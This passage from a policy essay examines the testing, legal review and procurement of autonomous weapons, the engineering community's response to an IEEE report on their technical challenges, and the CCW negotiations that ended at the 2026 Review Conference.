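Legal review depends on the same evidence, because a lawyer cannot judge whether the munition can distinguish military from civilian radars without knowing its error rates and the conditions in which the testers measured them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the treaty to review new weapons, a duty the guiding principles restate. The treaty does not define "new", so it is unclear when an update calls for another review.

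In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that states must repeat the review once a system has changed beyond a certain threshold. Contracts should therefore require manufacturers to accept repeated reviews and make any resulting changes. She does not define the threshold, but one sensible rule would be to review any update that changes what the weapon can attack or where the army may use it. A new radar signature would then require a review, but a clearer battery display would not.

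Pressure to buy quickly works against careful testing and review. The US Replicator initiative of August 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, while the Pentagon kept a directive that requires rigorous testing. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon can do both. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but there is little public information about how the review works.

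Delay also leads to deaths in a country under invasion, so an army may reasonably field a weapon with less evidence than it would want in peacetime. It could begin with tight limits on where the weapon is used and what it can target, and loosen them as results come in. This requires an honest account of what went wrong and someone with the authority to stop the limits from being loosened further. CNAS (2024) recommended that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI, and that they publish parts of their testing methods.

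### One function at a time

Armies usually introduce autonomy gradually. According to CNAS (2021), US weapons have had autonomous functions for about eight decades and include submunitions that select their own targets. A circling munition, for example, might begin as a drone that a pilot steers by radio. Engineers then add automatic navigation, a search pattern and software that identifies likely radars, and finally let it attack by itself when the radio link drops. Each change looks like a modest improvement, and a lawyer who reviews only the latest one may never consider the whole weapon.

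A special review for autonomous weapons doesn't necessarily catch this. The Pentagon created one in 2012, but Stumborg and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that nobody had yet proposed a weapon that required it. In a 2022 article, Conn suggested examining specific technologies as engineers develop them and asking whether society would want a weapon with that capability. This would start the discussion while designs are still easy to change. But many of these technologies also have civilian uses that society wants, and Conn and colleagues later stressed that AI techniques do not in themselves make a function problematic.

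Technology also moves easily between civilian and military work. Software that finds lost hikers from the air could help a drone find soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and fear that governments will respond by restricting publication and researchers' travel.

Police forces and border guards might want military systems, but they work under different laws. Human Rights Watch explains that under human rights law, force must be proportionate and necessary for a legitimate aim, and officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Police may not kill a sleeping suspect, even though an army may lawfully attack sleeping enemy soldiers. A system that reliably recognises enemy soldiers could pass every military test and still be unfit for police work, which requires judging whether someone poses an immediate threat.

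### The case for precision

Supporters of autonomy argue that it could reduce civilian harm. CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) points out that autonomous weapons do not suffer from fatigue or combat stress, which can cloud human judgement. They can also react faster than people. Mary Cummings, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), writes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to react, which can be too long against incoming rockets. She adds that people have disputed the accuracy of automated defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome.

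The disagreement has continued, for example at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where industry representatives argued that AI is precise, while technical experts warned of system failures and bias. Podar and Colijn (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also emphasise that the weapons are unpredictable, opaque and unreliable in operation.

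Showing that autonomy improves precision would require a fair comparison. Better sensors and guidance can make a weapon more precise whether or not a person chooses the target, so testers should compare the autonomous munition with a trained operator who has the same sensors and enough time to use them. Both should face the same weather, decoys and civilians. If operators wrongly harmed civilians in 2% of attacks and the autonomous munition did so in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 trial attacks with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

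They would also have to consider how the army's behaviour might change. At the operators' 2% rate, 1,000 attacks would harm civilians 20 times. If the new munition halves that rate but makes attacks so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 of them, those attacks would harm civilians 30 times.

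## How was the report received, and did it affect the Geneva talks?

The fullest known response to the Challenges report came from roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP laboratory. Faculty there had begun looking into the social effects of weaponised robots in 2020, and they held a campus symposium on the subject in May 2021, the month the report came out. In November 2021, Miracchi and colleagues announced that the lab would develop an initial response to the report "as quickly as possible", beginning with a workshop at an IEEE robotics conference in Philadelphia in May 2022.

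### The Pennsylvania plan

The workshop was supposed to produce working groups of academics and students, who would draft positions for roboticists to debate and refine. The ethics committee of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society could then develop these into a contribution from the whole discipline, endorsed by the society's executive committee. Prominent roboticists had already signed open letters calling for a ban, but Miracchi and colleagues expected a position adopted by the profession to have more effect than one from an ad hoc group. They planned one set of guidelines for people who design robots and another for people who use them. The second set would help a future group of government experts with technical questions, such as what meaningful human control requires.

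The organisers of the GRASP Lab's *ICRA 2022 Workshop on Addressing Ethical and Technical Challenges* borrowed most of the report's title. About 200 people registered, and some 60 attended in person and 15 remotely. According to Koditschek and colleagues, participants shared many of the report's concerns, especially that engineers find it hard to predict or explain what autonomous weapons systems will do, and therefore hard to verify them. Participants also said that robotics should reward researchers for reporting honestly what their systems cannot do, and should teach ethics more systematically. Koditschek and colleagues distinguish these two points from the report's concerns.

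Ruzena Bajcsy, who founded the lab and sat on the society's ethics committee, told the workshop that roboticists must be clear with their sponsors about what doesn't work. This matters for the testing problems in the Challenges report, because a buyer who has seen only successful demonstrations has little idea which conditions to test. As an example of industry guidelines influencing the law, Brendan Schulman of the robot maker Boston Dynamics said that drone companies' joint work on guidelines had led to a US requirement that each drone broadcast a unique serial number.

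About thirty people, roughly half of them students, said at the end of the day that they would join continuing groups. The GRASP Lab's web page on the initiative links to the 2021 symposium, the workshop and the workshop report, but not to any guidelines, position paper or decision by the robotics society. The groups may have met without publishing anything, but the known result is a record of one day's discussion, far less than the profession-wide position Miracchi and colleagues had planned.

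IEEE SA also invited engineers to comment on the Challenges report until 7 December 2022, but it does not appear to have published the comments or a revised report. The work led instead to the standing Research Group under Ariel Conn. IEEE does not mention the consultation in its summary of the group's Lifecycle framework, so it is unclear whether the comments changed anything.

### Looking for traces in Geneva

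No known CCW working paper, national statement or study by SIPRI, UNIDIR or the ICRC cites the Challenges report, though a search for its title could easily miss a footnote or a remark at a side event. The easily found citations are by engineers, in the two Pennsylvania papers and IEEE's own framework.

Apart from Conn's statements at the United Nations, people connected with the report had personal contact with diplomats. In Philadelphia, Conn and Denise Garcia were on the same workshop programme as Colonel Christopher Korpela, a robotics researcher at the US military academy who had represented the United States in the GGE. Korpela said that predictability and reliability remained major challenges, which is also a theme of the report. But he could have learned that in Geneva or from his own research, and Koditschek and colleagues do not record him mentioning the report. At a 2025 event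 outside the CCW, summarised in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anja Kaspersen of IEEE warned against treating AI as a simple tool. Her appearance shows that IEEE took part in the wider debate, but it does not link the report to the GGE.

The GGE's September 2026 text covers some of the same ground as the report. Under that text, states should limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias and bias in data and AI models. The overlap is weak evidence that the report influenced the text, because SIPRI and the ICRC had recommended limits on targets, area and duration in 2020, a year before the IEEE SA report.

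In early 2026 the draft was moving away from some of the engineers' concerns. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in informal consultations complained that it lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability that delegations had previously agreed. This evidence gives no good reason to claim that the Challenges report influenced the talks.

### From elements to an instrument

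In December 2021, seven months after the report came out, the CCW's Sixth Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In May 2022, Garcia told the Philadelphia workshop that the talks were making very little progress.

In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding text, so delegations could keep discussing what it should contain while they still disagreed about its legal force. The Dutch chair began presenting drafts in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the current draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW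 GGE* (2026).

The GGE adopted its final set of elements by consensus that month. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. It added that a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support but was left out of the final text.

Governments then had to decide what to do with the elements. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, 163 states voted on 29 October for a resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the Review Conference's committees, had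 already proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a year earlier. The United States proposed a slower process that would produce a non-binding text.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
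| Austria and six others | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted in November 2026 | An instrument of unsettled legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 but could not adopt its agenda. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states supported such an instrument by the middle of the week. They were a clear majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the decision required consensus.

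Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters of a treaty made concessions during the last night. They first gave up their demand for a protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, the GGE would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of these closed meetings depends partly on what delegates told him. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected.

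日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper article based on the final document, reports that the adopted mandate requires the GGE to write an instrument specifying which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The GGE will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report to the CCW's members must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. The GGE will adopt that report also by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation.

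The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and Løvold concluded that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. The Swiss view has some basis, since the GGE previously had three years to collect elements and now has two to write the instrument itself. But its members have not agreed to be legally bound by anything it writes.

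### Two uses for a list of problems

None of these governments is known to have used the Challenges report, but supporters and opponents of a treaty could both find arguments in it.

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Someone who shares that aim could cite the report's categories on robustness, testing and data. They could argue that if nobody can establish how a circling munition behaves in heavy rain or after a software update, the law should forbid its use in those conditions until somebody can. The army that wants the weapon would then have to produce the evidence.

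The United States could draw the opposite conclusion. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that proper use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Its diplomats could add that engineers are still working out how to test systems that learn, so a treaty written in 2028 might require methods obsolete by 2031. Existing international humanitarian law would apply in the meantime, and armies could adopt better tests as engineers develop them.

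Japan has taken a similar position. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it asked for effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and stressed that states with advanced technology must take part. The list of problems gives that argument some support, because the states with the most advanced weapons probably also have much of the data and expertise needed to solve them, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. But if every rule requires those states to take part, they can also decide how weak it will be. 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from public documents what Japan said at the 2026 conference, so Japan's position may have changed.

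### Does detail delay rules?

A list of unsolved problems can give governments a reason to wait. The seven states that proposed a protocol for 2027 wanted to deal with the remaining issues during negotiations instead of repeating the earlier discussion. They were objecting to another round of talks in the GGE, but their argument also applies to a demand that engineers solve every problem first. The GGE will have 20 meeting days in 2027 and 2028. To settle all of the report's 60 or more challenges in that time, it would have to reach consensus on at least three a day, while new techniques added others.

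Armies will keep buying and using these weapons during the talks. Bode et al. (2023) argue that without a global framework, the way states use weapons with AI and autonomous features will continue to shape the norms of war. A government that later joins negotiations may want the rules to permit whatever its forces already do. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned shortly before the Review Conference that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to advancing technology.

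The essay *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* also complains of almost ten wasted years in Geneva, but it faults the campaigners. It describes how Human Rights Watch and others first sought a total ban on autonomous weapons, then a ban on offensive ones only, and then a requirement of meaningful human control. On that account, the changes in the main demand could delay the talks even without a long list of technical questions.

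The case for technical detail is that nobody can apply a rule without workable terms. Conn made this point about "meaningful human control" in Philadelphia. A commander required to keep such control needs to know whether four seconds and a confidence figure on a screen are enough, and so does a court deciding whether the commander broke the law. Ryan Gariepy, the robotics executive, told the same workshop that the discussion needed specific examples of weapons in use or in development. But he blamed the slow progress mainly on politics, because national and commercial interests work against limits on these weapons.

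The events of November 2026 support Gariepy's explanation. By then the GGE had agreed on a definition and a list of practical measures, and the last dispute was over whether states would negotiate at all. Løvold reports that the head of Russia's delegation said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, and a better account of technical problems such as sensor failure in rain would not have changed those instructions.

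The GGE left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, for which technical detail would matter more. Every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, since even a shell can land off target. A workable ban would need a threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a rule about which conditions testers must cover, and engineers would have to help choose it.

In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before armies had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. That ban was easier to draft because negotiators could define the weapon by one intended effect, permanent blindness. Autonomous weapons have no single effect that sets them apart, so a treaty on them would need more technical work. Negotiators could leave some of that work until later by agreeing on a duty, such as using a weapon only in conditions covered by its testing, and letting experts update the required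 tests. This would meet the American concern that technology changes faster than treaties, but not the US objection to new legal limits.
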